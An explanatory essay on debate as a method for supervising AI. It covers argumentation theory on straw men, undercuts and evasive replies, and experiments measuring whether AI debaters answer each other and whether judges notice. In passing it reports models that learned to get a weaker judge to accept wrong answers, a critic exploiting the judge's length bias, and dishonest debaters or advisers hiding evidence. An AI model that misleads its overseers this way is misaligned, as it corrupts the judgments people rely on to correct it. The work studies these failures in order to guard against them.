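# Talking past each other in AI debate: whether debaters answer the actual argument and whether judges notice

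## How debate is meant to supervise AI, and why replies matter

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems defend opposing answers to a question. A less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them unaided.

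Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. This requires raters who can tell good work from bad. A rater who couldn't make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it did one, but may be unable to spot a mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that in such cases RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

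*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using AI itself to help people judge an AI's answers. If a person cannot see the flaw in an answer, a second system can point to it. If the person cannot tell whether the alleged flaw is real, the first system can explain what is wrong with the objection, and the two can keep responding to each other in this way. The paper turns this exchange into a game in which one agent's win is the other's loss. Both agents see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to some limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training works by self-play, as with the programs that taught themselves Go. A model debates itself repeatedly, with the judge's verdicts as its reward. After training, the system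 can give its answer without a debate.

### A debate about a holiday

The proposal's example starts from the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of passports and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali possible again.

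The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. In the example, the judge was sure of Bali after the second statement but didn't yet know about the passport problem, and was sure of Alaska after the third but didn't yet know about the expedited service. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, says the debate is meant to narrow to simpler and simpler factual disputes until it reaches one the judge can settle directly. The example narrows in this way, from which place makes the better holiday to how long a passport takes, which the judge can settle directly.

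If Bob had instead replied to the passport objection by saying that Bali has nicer beaches, he would have said something true and relevant without answering the objection. A careful judge would then have to choose Alaska, even though Bob could have won by mentioning expedited passport service. A careless judge might be swayed by the beaches and choose Bali, which is the right answer, but would have chosen it even if expedited service didn't exist. Neither verdict depends on whether expedited service is available, which is the fact that decides the question.

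### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both agents, meaning that both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing only its own).

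The mathematics behind that hope shows how much work the reply has to do. Let *q* be the question, *x* Alice's statement, *y* Bob's reply and *H* the judge, who outputs 1 when siding with Alice. In a debate of two turns Alice has a winning case if

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

that is, if she can find a statement that survives every possible reply. Add more turns and the quantifiers go on alternating. With perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks could then settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the second debater, the same judge reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. But no real debate tries every *y*. It tries one, and the result stands for all the others only if Bob picked the strongest reply there was.

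Irving and colleagues illustrate debate by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims 78,500. The judge cannot check that total but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must therefore also give a count for each half of the range. She gives 41,540 for the lower half, which is two too many, and 36,960 for the upper half, which is correct. Bob then chooses which half to dispute. If he chooses the lower half, Alice must split it again, and at least one new count will be too high. If Bob keeps disputing a half with a false count, after about twenty splits Alice is defending a false count for a single number, which the judge tests. If he instead chooses the upper half, every count she gives from then on can be true, and she wins with a false total that Bob could have refuted by disputing the lower half.

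The experimental support in the 2018 paper is slight by comparison. The judge was an image classifier that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. Holding the liar to one claim evidently helped the honest agent, which won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game. Agents that can only choose pixels cannot misdescribe an opponent's argument or change the subject, so the result applies to verbal debate only by analogy.

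### One line of argument, or free speeches

The holiday debate is short because it follows a single line of argument and doesn't list the beaches, the February weather in Alaska or the merits of Hawaii. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone, so the debaters' job is to pick out one path through it. A debater who leaves the path loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

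A debater in the original design therefore need not answer everything, because finding one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalizes speakers who leave arguments unanswered, and Irving and colleagues expected that judges might find their rule unintuitive. For example, if Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. The rule is also awkward for cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, since refuting one piece proves little. For these cases, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

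Under these rules, the judge can also draw a conclusion when a debater does not reply. In an informal version of the game, Alice and Bob argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can win by revealing it himself, so when he declines, the judge may take her statement as true.

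Most experiments since then have used looser formats. Michael and colleagues let each debater write up to 750 characters a turn on whatever seemed useful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each side three turns of at most 100 words. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, borrowed from school and college debating. Each side sets the scene of a detective story, accuses a suspect, and then delivers a rebuttal. The debater is asked to use the rebuttal both to challenge the rival accusation and to strengthen its own, but decides how to divide the speech between the two.

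No rule in these formats specifies which point is in dispute. A debater can ignore the opponent's best argument, or answer a different one, and be penalized only if the judge notices. In the single-path design, this was a losing move by definition, although that design has other problems that later protocols try to fix. Evidence that debaters ignore each other in free speeches therefore counts against the common experimental format more directly than against the 2018 proposal.

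### How experiments set up a debate

To test debate, researchers need questions that they know the answers to but the judge cannot answer. They usually give the debaters more information than the judge, as a stand-in for greater intelligence. In a hidden-information debate, the debaters can read a text, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, and their software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time.

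The comparison figure was 74%, from a protocol the same researchers introduced called consultancy. The judge questions one adviser, who has no opponent and argues for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per turn, so the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an unreliable expert advises someone who cannot check the expert's claims. In 52% of the cases where a consultancy judge went wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

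Beating consultancy is a low bar, however. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares it to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time. A fairer variant, open consultancy, lets the adviser argue for the answer it believes. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than with no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nine tasks, with AI debaters and AI judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate clearly helped when a text was hidden from the judge, but it helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and logic.

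Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, interpret this pattern as a sign that some of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. That seems right. A well-chosen quotation can lead a judge to the correct answer even if neither side responds to the other, so a high score in a hidden-information debate is weak evidence that the replies were good.

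Carro and colleagues relied on the judges' ignorance of ten scientific and technological topics instead of hiding a text from them. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy did not raise it. Weaker AI judges gained accuracy in some settings and lost it in others.

Experiments also differ in turn order. The second speaker reads the first speaker's statement before replying when turns are sequential, while both debaters write at once and see only the earlier rounds when turns are simultaneous. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by sequential turns. Carro and colleagues kept every turn simultaneous because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in judge accuracy.

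The difference between simultaneous and sequential debate still matters considerably when counting replies. In a simultaneous debate, the opening round contains no replies, every later reply comes a round late, and neither side can answer what the other says in the last round. In a sequential debate, only the second speaker's final speech must go unanswered. Some arguments therefore go unanswered because of the order of speeches, and a fair measure of evasion has to exclude them.

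### Debate as teamwork

A separate line of research uses "debate" to mean a method for making models' own output more accurate, with no weaker judge to persuade. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise until they agree. Theorists disagree about whether this improves accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one analysis proving that such a group converges on the truth if it starts with a correct seed, and another finding no expected improvement when the agents are alike and information flows equally among them.

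In cooperative debate, an agent is supposed to drop its answer when it reads a better argument, but in debate used for oversight, an agent that does this loses. The incentives to dodge an argument are therefore very different, and findings about responsiveness in one kind of debate should be applied to the other only with care.

### What depends on the replies

Debate for oversight has recently moved from experiments on judges to use in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. But in early runs with no word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost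 every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. Well over half of the solver's answers were correct at the start of training, so the critic was presumably beating many correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words on critiques restored the balance between solver and critic.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents one that relies mainly on debate training. It argues that the system has become good at the debate game, and that being good at the game means being mostly honest. The second claim fails if bad arguments can win unanswered, either because the opponent overlooked them or because they are obfuscated, meaning that they have a flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

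A good reply helps only if the judge can tell it from a bad one. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that a flaw helps the judge only once the judge recognises it as a flaw. Accuracy figures reveal little about whether debaters answer each other's arguments well or whether judges can tell, because they record only the verdict. How often do replies miss the argument they are supposed to answer? Do judges notice when this happens? And can anyone measure the misses well enough to find rules that make them rarer?

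## What counts as answering an argument

Counting the replies that fail to answer an argument requires a definition of answering one. Most of the vocabulary comes from argumentation theory, which draws on philosophy, logic and the study of communication. Its theorists took their examples from parliaments, courtrooms, book reviews and classrooms, so applying their ideas to AI debaters extends them to a new setting.

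Suppose a debater says, "Close the bridge. Inspectors found cracks in two cables, and one cracked cable puts it below the safety margin." The conclusion is that the city should close the bridge, and the two claims in the second sentence are the premises. The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion. It relies on the unstated assumption that a bridge below its safety margin should be closed.

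### Three direct attacks

An opponent can attack a premise, the inference or the conclusion. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) describes this division as widely accepted among AI researchers who study argument.

A debater might attack a premise by saying, "The inspectors went back on Tuesday and found that both marks were scratches in the paint." If that is true, the argument loses its factual basis, although the bridge may still need to close for some other reason.

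Someone might attack the inference by replying, "Engineers calculated that margin for lorries, and the bridge now carries only bicycles." Both premises can still be true, and the bridge may still be unsafe for bicycles, but falling below this margin is no longer a good reason to close it. The philosopher John Pollock called such a reply an undercutting defeater, or undercut. His *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of an ornithologist named Herbert who reports that not all swans are white. A reliable acquaintance then warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning removes the reason for believing Herbert's report, but it is no evidence that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

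A debater could attack the conclusion by saying, "Keep the bridge open, because ambulances have no other way to reach the hospital." The debater accepts the points about the cracks and the margin but gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater, but debaters use "rebuttal" for any speech that answers the other side, so "attack on the conclusion" is clearer.

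Pollock notes that an attack on a conclusion works in both directions. The ambulances count against closing the bridge, but the cracks count equally against keeping it open. If two equally reliable people come in from outside and disagree about whether it is raining, he thinks we should believe neither. A judge who hears only an attack on the conclusion therefore still has both arguments to weigh. An undercut works in one direction, so the point about bicycles weakens the case for closure without being weakened by it. But if someone then shows that lorries still cross at night, the undercut fails and the original argument regains its force. An unanswered undercut can therefore mislead a judge as badly as the argument it attacks.

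Some arguments can be attacked only through their premises. If John was in Holland Park this morning and Holland Park is in London, then John must have been in London. Modgil and Prakken (2013) use this example in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* to explain why their formal system allows an inference to be attacked only if it can fail. They also discuss a proposal to turn every undercut, or attack on an inference, into an attack on a premise by writing the missing assumption into the argument. In the bridge example, that assumption would be that the margin suits the traffic the bridge now carries. Modgil and Prakken prefer to keep the two kinds of attack separate, partly because this is closer to how people reason. The reply about the bridge is direct either way, but two people labelling the same transcript could reasonably disagree about whether it attacks a premise or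 an inference.

### Seven ways to miss

Each of these replies leaves the bridge argument standing.

| Kind of miss | Reply | Why the argument survives |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral rebuttal | "Only one cable has a crack. The other mark is a scratch." | One cracked cable is enough. |
| Straw man | "We can't shut every old bridge in the city over a bit of rust." | The debater wanted to close one bridge, because of cracks. |
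| Weak man | "The residents' association wants it shut because of the noise. Noise is no reason to close a main road." | The noise argument is someone else's. |
| Hollow man | "Some people think we should never have built bridges at all." | Nobody in the dispute thinks this. |
| Change of subject | "The council has been cutting bus services for years." | The bus services have nothing to do with the cables. |
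| Repetition | "As I said at the start, this bridge is a much-loved landmark." | The judge has already heard this, and it doesn't bear on the cables. |
| Silence | No later speech answers the argument. | Nothing disputes it. |

The peripheral rebuttal is probably the hardest of these to spot, because it repeats the opponent's claim accurately, may refute it, and seems to halve the evidence. It fails only because of the second premise. If the debater had said that *two* cracked cables put the bridge below its margin, the same rebuttal would have been a direct and possibly decisive attack. A judge must know what the conclusion depends on to recognise a peripheral rebuttal.

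Walton and Macagno show with short examples that a straw man can distort any part of an argument. In one, a critic of government policy cites a number of scientific studies, and an opponent distorts this premise by mocking the critic for relying on just one. In another, a speaker explains that a motion won a majority but failed because too few members were present. An opponent distorts the inference by lamenting that majority rule no longer applies in parliament, as if the rule had never had exceptions. In a third, a citizen wants to ban broadcast advertising of beer and wine because it encourages teenagers to drink. An industry representative distorts the conclusion by answering that you cannot get people to give up drinking, which the citizen never proposed. Walton and Macagno add that this reply isn't worthless. If nobody can persuade people to give up drinking, then nobody can persuade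 teenagers either, so the reply still bears on the argument even though it distorts the conclusion.

A speaker can also misrepresent the state of a debate by choosing a weak opponent. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006), as summarised in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), distinguishes this tactic from misstating the opponent's argument. Later writers call it the weak man. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) adds the hollow man, in which the speaker replaces the opposing view with an invented one. According to *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the phrase "some say" is often a sign of a hollow man, since it lets the speaker avoid naming anyone.

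A weak man can also target a weak argument that the opponent actually made. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the hypothetical example of someone who defends locally grown food for several independent reasons: it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, it travels a shorter distance, and it supports local farms. A critic replies that the fuel savings from transport are tiny and dismisses the whole movement as ludicrous. The critic may be right about fuel, and the reply directly addresses one argument, but the critic is wrong to claim victory over the others without answering them. Anyone scoring a debate should distinguish this mistake from the reply about bridge noise, which doesn't address the debater's case at all.

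A real change of subject may be very effective. In the Canadian House of Commons in 1970, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau resisted sending a government plane to Biafra because it would have to refuel mid-Atlantic. An opposition member known for his drinking, who had bought the plane for the government, said it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau replied that it wouldn't need to stop if the member came along and breathed into the tank. As van Eemeren points out in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, the joke let Trudeau avoid defending what he had said.

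Some personal attacks do address the argument, though. The warning about Herbert is a proper undercut because the argument relied on his expertise. Saying that the bridge inspectors had no training would be an equally direct answer.

Repetition is hard to define in a debate between two opposing answers, because any reason for one answer is also a reason against the other. On a loose reading, every reason a debater gives attacks the opponent's conclusion, so no reply could fail to answer the opponent. A workable taxonomy has to count a separate reason as an attack on the conclusion only if it could change the mind of someone who also accepts the opponent's argument. Unlike a landmark's popularity, the need for ambulance access meets this test, since a reasonable person could believe the bridge is cracked and still keep it open for the hospital's sake. If the judge has already heard the reason,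 the debater must add something, such as an explanation of why the ambulances matter more than the risk of collapse.

### A procedure for sorting replies

The following steps sort one reply to one argument. If a debater makes three arguments, the procedure runs three times.

1. Check whether the debater had a turn in which to answer. If not, leave the argument out of the count. If there was a turn and the debater offered nothing in answer, record silence.
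2. Ask what the reply disputes. If it disputes a particular claim, go to step 3. If it only offers a separate consideration, go to step 5.
3. Look for the disputed claim in the opponent's own words, or among the assumptions the argument needs. If it is there, go to step 4. If the reply distorts something the opponent said, record a straw man. If the claim belongs to an ally, record a weak man, and if it belongs to nobody, a hollow man.
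4. Suppose the reply is entirely correct. If the argument supports its conclusion as well as it did before, record a peripheral rebuttal. Otherwise the reply is direct. Record an attack on a premise if it casts doubt on one, an undercut if the premises survive but no longer support the conclusion, and an attack on the conclusion if it disputes the conclusion itself.
5. If the judge has already heard the consideration and the debater adds nothing to it, record repetition. If a judge who accepted both the consideration and the argument could reasonably reject the conclusion, record an attack on the conclusion. Otherwise record a change of subject.

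Under step 4, a reply can answer an argument directly and still be false or unsupported, so responsiveness is only one part of a good reply. A debater who lies about the scratches has still answered the argument directly, and the other side has to expose the lie. A bare "the cables are fine" also counts as direct, although it gives the judge little reason to believe it.

Step 3 is the most likely to cause disagreement. Walton and Macagno offer a more detailed, nine-step test for it. The assessor identifies the proposition under attack, decides whether it is a premise, an inference or a conclusion, and looks for the original text. If the assessor finds none, the attacker must produce some or withdraw. Otherwise, the assessor compares the original with the attacked version and decides whether the two are close enough. Walton and Macagno treat the verdict as provisional, because a better interpretation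 of the original could overturn it.

It is hard to judge whether a restatement is "close enough" to the original. In 1961 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper published a scathing review of A. J. P. Taylor's book on the origins of the Second World War. Taylor answered with a two-column table that set statements from the review beside passages from the book. One row quoted Trevor-Roper's claim that Taylor thought Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest demands". In the passage beside it, Taylor neither called the demands modest nor recommended conceding them. Trevor-Roper responded that he had been summarising a thesis spread over many inconsistent passages, which no single quotation could represent. Walton and Macagno find his defence weak overall but accept this point. Setting a summary beside a single quotation can make a charge of distortion look more conclusive than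 it is.

Aikin and Casey observe that to detect a straw man, you need to know what the opponent actually argued, and readers of a hostile review often haven't read the book. Straw men should be easier to detect in debates for AI oversight, because the judge has the opponent's whole argument in the transcript, often in about 100 words. Peripheral rebuttals should be a bigger problem for the judge than straw men, because the transcript may not show which details the conclusion depends on.

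### The rule against attacking the wrong position

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst turned the objection to straw men into a formal rule. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats argument as a way for two parties to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. It sets out ten rules for doing so and defines a fallacy as a breach of any of them. The Standpoint Rule, as worded in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023), forbids attacks on a standpoint "that has not actually been put forward by the other party", because two people can't settle their disagreement if one of them is testing a position the other doesn't hold. Walton and Macagno extend the requirement from standpoints to whole arguments, so an attack on a premise must concern a premise the opponent used.

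The Standpoint Rule covers only some of the misses. A debater who points out that one of the marks is a scratch obeys it, and so does a debater who says nothing. Other rules cover some of the rest. Under the Obligation to Defend Rule, people who advance a standpoint may not refuse to defend it when asked, so they can't ignore a challenge to their own case. Under the Concluding Rule, nobody may go on doubting a standpoint after the other side has defended it conclusively. But none of the ten rules requires a critic to address the part of an argument that matters most.

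Some evidence suggests that ordinary people share these norms. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe a series of experiments, completed in 2008, in which participants rated how reasonable they found contributions to short invented dialogues. They rated 23 of the 24 types of fallacy below the neutral midpoint; the exception was answering criticism by accusing the critic of the same fault. However, the fallacies tested broke only four of the ten rules, and the Standpoint Rule wasn't one of them, so the results don't directly show that people object to straw men, let alone that they would spot one in a long debate.

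### Graham's ranking of disagreement

In *How to Disagree*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2008) ranks replies in seven levels, numbered DH0 to DH6 for "disagreement hierarchy". The lowest is name-calling, followed by attacks on the author and complaints about tone. DH3 is contradiction, which states the opposing case with little or no evidence. DH4, counterargument, adds reasoning or evidence but may address something slightly different from the original claim. DH5 is refutation, which usually means quoting a passage and explaining why it is mistaken. The highest level, DH6, is refuting the central point or something it depends on.

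A reply that refutes only a minor point doesn't reach the top level of Graham's ranking. To reach it, a critic must state the opponent's main point, which makes a misreading easier to catch. The ranking describes only the form of a reply, so a top-level reply can still be completely wrong. But Graham argues that a low level limits how convincing a reply can be, and that complaints about tone are never convincing.

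The ranking combines the form of a reply with the importance of its target, so a trivial reply can outrank an important one. The refutation about the scratch sits at level 5 though it has no bearing on whether the bridge closes, while the counterargument about ambulances, which could decide the question, sits at level 4. *Suggesting some revisions to Graham's hierarchy of disagreement* proposes dropping the top level and requiring both counterarguments and refutations to address the central point. That seems better, though scoring form and importance separately would make measurement cleaner still.

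Undercuts also don't fit the ranking well. Graham warns that critics who can't find a quotation to disagree with may be arguing with a straw man. But the reply about bicycles attacks the debater's argument directly without disagreeing with anything the debater said. A scoring scheme that rewarded debaters for quoting a mistaken sentence would probably undervalue replies like this.

### Misses that nobody intends

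A debater who deliberately avoids the opponent's actual argument usually does so for an audience. *Fooling the Victim* (2021) agrees with earlier work that the typical straw man fools someone other than the victim, the person whose argument is distorted. In a debate for oversight, the person to fool is the judge, and the victim is the opposing debater, who can object at least until the final speech.

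Many failures to answer an argument are unintentional, however. Graham believes that people arguing passionately are more often than not arguing about two different things, and sometimes agree without noticing. He is an essayist and offers no count to support this impression, but the problem is familiar. Rules that punish evasion won't help when both debaters believe they are answering each other.

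In a verbal dispute, the parties disagree only because they use a word differently. Suppose one debater calls the bridge unsafe, meaning that it is below the official margin, and the other calls it safe, meaning that it won't fall down this week. Both can be right. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such cases in a 2011 paper. The parties try to restate their disagreement without the disputed word, and if no disagreement remains, the dispute was verbal. Without "safe" and "unsafe", the debaters have to talk about the margin and the chance of collapse this week, and they may find that they agree on both.

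Disputes about words can also involve substantive disagreements. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, imagines a candidate for head of a university department who says he has written a number of books on the topic. A member of the search committee objects that she can find only one with him as single or first author. He replies that he often writes with colleagues, that another book is awaiting publication, and that he is about to submit one more. Lewiński argues that the meaning of "book" is not fixed enough to show that either of them is distorting the other's position. If they applied Chalmers's test and stopped using the word, they could agree on a list of manuscripts and still disagree about which ones should count towards the job, a question worth arguing about.

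Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that ordinary argument works only where people share a background of beliefs and preferences. In a deep disagreement, people lack that background, and they may be careful, unbiased and consistent yet still unable to settle their dispute by argument. One debater might hold that a city must never expose people to a danger it could remove, while the other holds that it must weigh every danger against the cost of removing it. Each can answer every point the other makes, directly and in good faith, without changing anyone's mind. Scoring this as talking past each other would be a mistake, because the replies do address the arguments. Most oversight experiments ask factual questions with known answers, so deep disagreements should be rare in them, but they would matter more if people used debate to supervise an AI's moral or political judgments.

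### When a debater may leave a point alone

A good critic does not always answer every part of an argument. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* defends the "strategy of the easiest objection", in which a critic attacks whatever looks easiest to refute. If a complicated argument depends on one small false premise, there is little reason to spend time on the parts that are probably sound. Lewiński compares this to a chess player attacking the weakest point in an opponent's position. The original debate design followed similar reasoning, since one flaw was enough to win.

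Whether the strategy is fair depends on how the opponent's reasons support the conclusion. The two premises about the bridge support it only in combination. If the cables have no cracks, it doesn't matter how many cracked cables the bridge can tolerate, so a debater who refutes the first premise can ignore the second. But the reasons for buying local food are independent, so refuting the claim about fuel doesn't weaken the others. Coverage, the share of the opponent's arguments that receive a responsive reply, should therefore count whole arguments and not individual premises. Otherwise, a debater would score lower for stopping after a decisive objection.

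*Don't Feed The Trolls* gives several situations in which it is reasonable to ignore a point, for example when it is unlikely to be relevant, or when there isn't enough time to answer it and there are clearer issues to address. These reasons have some force when a debater has only 100 words a turn. A debater may also ignore a point because it is true and harmless. But a judge can't tell from silence alone which of these reasons applies, or whether the debater has no answer. A few words, such as "even if both cables are cracked", are enough to make this clear.

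### Reframing and charity

A reply can also answer an argument by changing the question. Graham allows critics to argue against something slightly different if they think the author missed the heart of the matter, as long as they say they are doing so. For example, a debater might reply, "What matters is which route is more dangerous. If we close this bridge, the traffic will use the one upstream, which has six cracked cables." This reply compares two bridges instead of assessing one, but it still answers the argument, because knowing which route is more dangerous would help the judge decide whether to close the bridge. "What matters is who let the bridge get into this state" also changes the question, but it doesn't answer the argument, because knowing who was responsible wouldn't help the judge make that decision.

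Restating an opponent's argument in its best form is usually good practice. It follows the principle of charity, which is to choose the most reasonable interpretation of unclear words. But Lewiński points out that in a dispute between two people, being charitable to one side can be uncharitable to the other. In his example, a student says that the weekend wasn't bad because "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert. If only one friend got in, the charitable reading is that "some" means at least one. But this makes a critic who took "some" in its usual sense, as three or more, look mistaken when their objection was fair. If the assessor tries to favour both, the defence and the attack concern different claims, so the two sides are arguing at cross-purposes.

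*Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a television interview, broadcast in 2012, in which the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's refusal ever to raise taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan. This claim was much more defensible than Cantor's, but it wasn't the one under discussion, and it made Stahl's accurate question look ignorant. The paper calls this kind of improvement an "iron man".

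A debater can use the same device against an opponent by saying, "Surely you only mean that we should keep lorries off the bridge, and I'd be happy with that." The debater attributes a moderate, sensible view to the opponent and avoids having to argue against closing the bridge. Under the sorting procedure this is a straw man, even though the substituted claim is easier to defend than the original.

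Lewiński's solution is to restrict charity to neutral assessors, who should use it only when real doubt remains and should let the context decide which side benefits. The arguers may press any plausible reading. A debate judge is in the assessor's position. Lewiński also sees little reason to be charitable when the doubt comes from deliberate vagueness, since a speaker can say "some", let the audience hear "many", and retreat to "at least one" when criticized.

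Unlike a dead philosopher or an absent politician, a debater who is misread can use their next turn to say what they meant. Lewiński cautions that people may be mistaken or dishonest about their own earlier words, so a judge should check the clarification against the transcript. If the misreading comes in the last speech, the judge has only the transcript.

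## How often debaters in oversight experiments fail to answer, and why

Only one oversight experiment appears to have asked its judges directly how well the debaters answered each other. In that experiment, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran hidden-information debates about science fiction stories, 154 between people and 87 in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued both sides. Human judges chose the right answer in 84% of the human debates and 78% of the GPT-4 debates.

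### The 2023 ratings

After each debate, the judge rated how well each debater had clashed with the other's arguments, from 1 ("No clash") to 5 ("Addressed all arguments"). Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The gap was much smaller for quality of evidence, where humans averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 2.2. The humans' clash score is perhaps more surprising than GPT-4's, because it was below the middle of the scale even though most of them were competitive debaters, used to losing marks for unanswered arguments.

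These scores don't support many further conclusions. The form defined only the two ends of the scale, so a 2.5 might mean that a debater answered about half of the opposing arguments, or answered all of them weakly. Judges filled in the form after learning the right answer, which may have affected their view of a debater who had just misled them. They also evidently knew when a debater was a model, since they shared tips such as prompting it as they would prompt ChatGPT.

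GPT-4's prompt did little to encourage replies. It told debaters to point out flaws in the other side's case, but also allowed them to ignore objections, with a warning that the opponent might keep raising the important ones. A year later, Kenton and colleagues instructed their debaters to list the opponent's critiques in the third round, work out the best counterargument and find quotations to support it. The score of 1.6 therefore describes one model from 2023 under a permissive prompt, and better instructions alone might have raised it.

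GPT-4 also repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material was repeated from earlier in the debate, against 3% in the human debates, even though the instruction not to reuse a quotation appeared twice in its prompt. Most of this repetition was probably a general tendency of the model rather than a way to avoid arguments it couldn't answer, because it also repeated 26% of its quoted material in consultancy, where it had no opponent.

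### One unanswered argument

Michael and colleagues published a few transcripts chosen for their interest, and one shows how an argument can go unanswered. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A correctly says he wanted scapegoats for his own plan. Debater B says he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

A argues that Pashkov needed an ambulance to swap places with an American colonel, and that the Cubans took the blame for stealing it. B replies, "I'm not sure how this ambulance is relevant to the story", although A has just explained its role, and returns to the alliance between Russia and Cuba. In the next round A adds that Pashkov took an invoice for ammunition from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, where the police could connect it to them. B's last speech quotes the passage in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but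 doesn't dispute A's explanation of it. The judge's confidence in A had gone from 50% to 30% and then 60%. The judge raises it to 99%, noting that A's evidence comes from later in the story and that "B hasn't contested any of it".

B was at least partly responding to the judge, who had asked twice for a longer quotation from the arms sale. B spent the last speech supplying as much of it as the limit allowed. Judges in this experiment could question the debaters between rounds, and a debater with 750 characters may have to choose between satisfying the judge and answering the opponent.

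### What went wrong in the lost debates

Michael and colleagues also read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and tagged each with one or more errors.

| Error | Share of wrongly judged debates | Share of wrongly judged consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
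| Dishonest debater played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Lack of clash: debater did not respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge relied on the honest debater's superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
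| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Honest debater said something false and got caught | 8% | 4% |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
| Story only implied the right answer | 4% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

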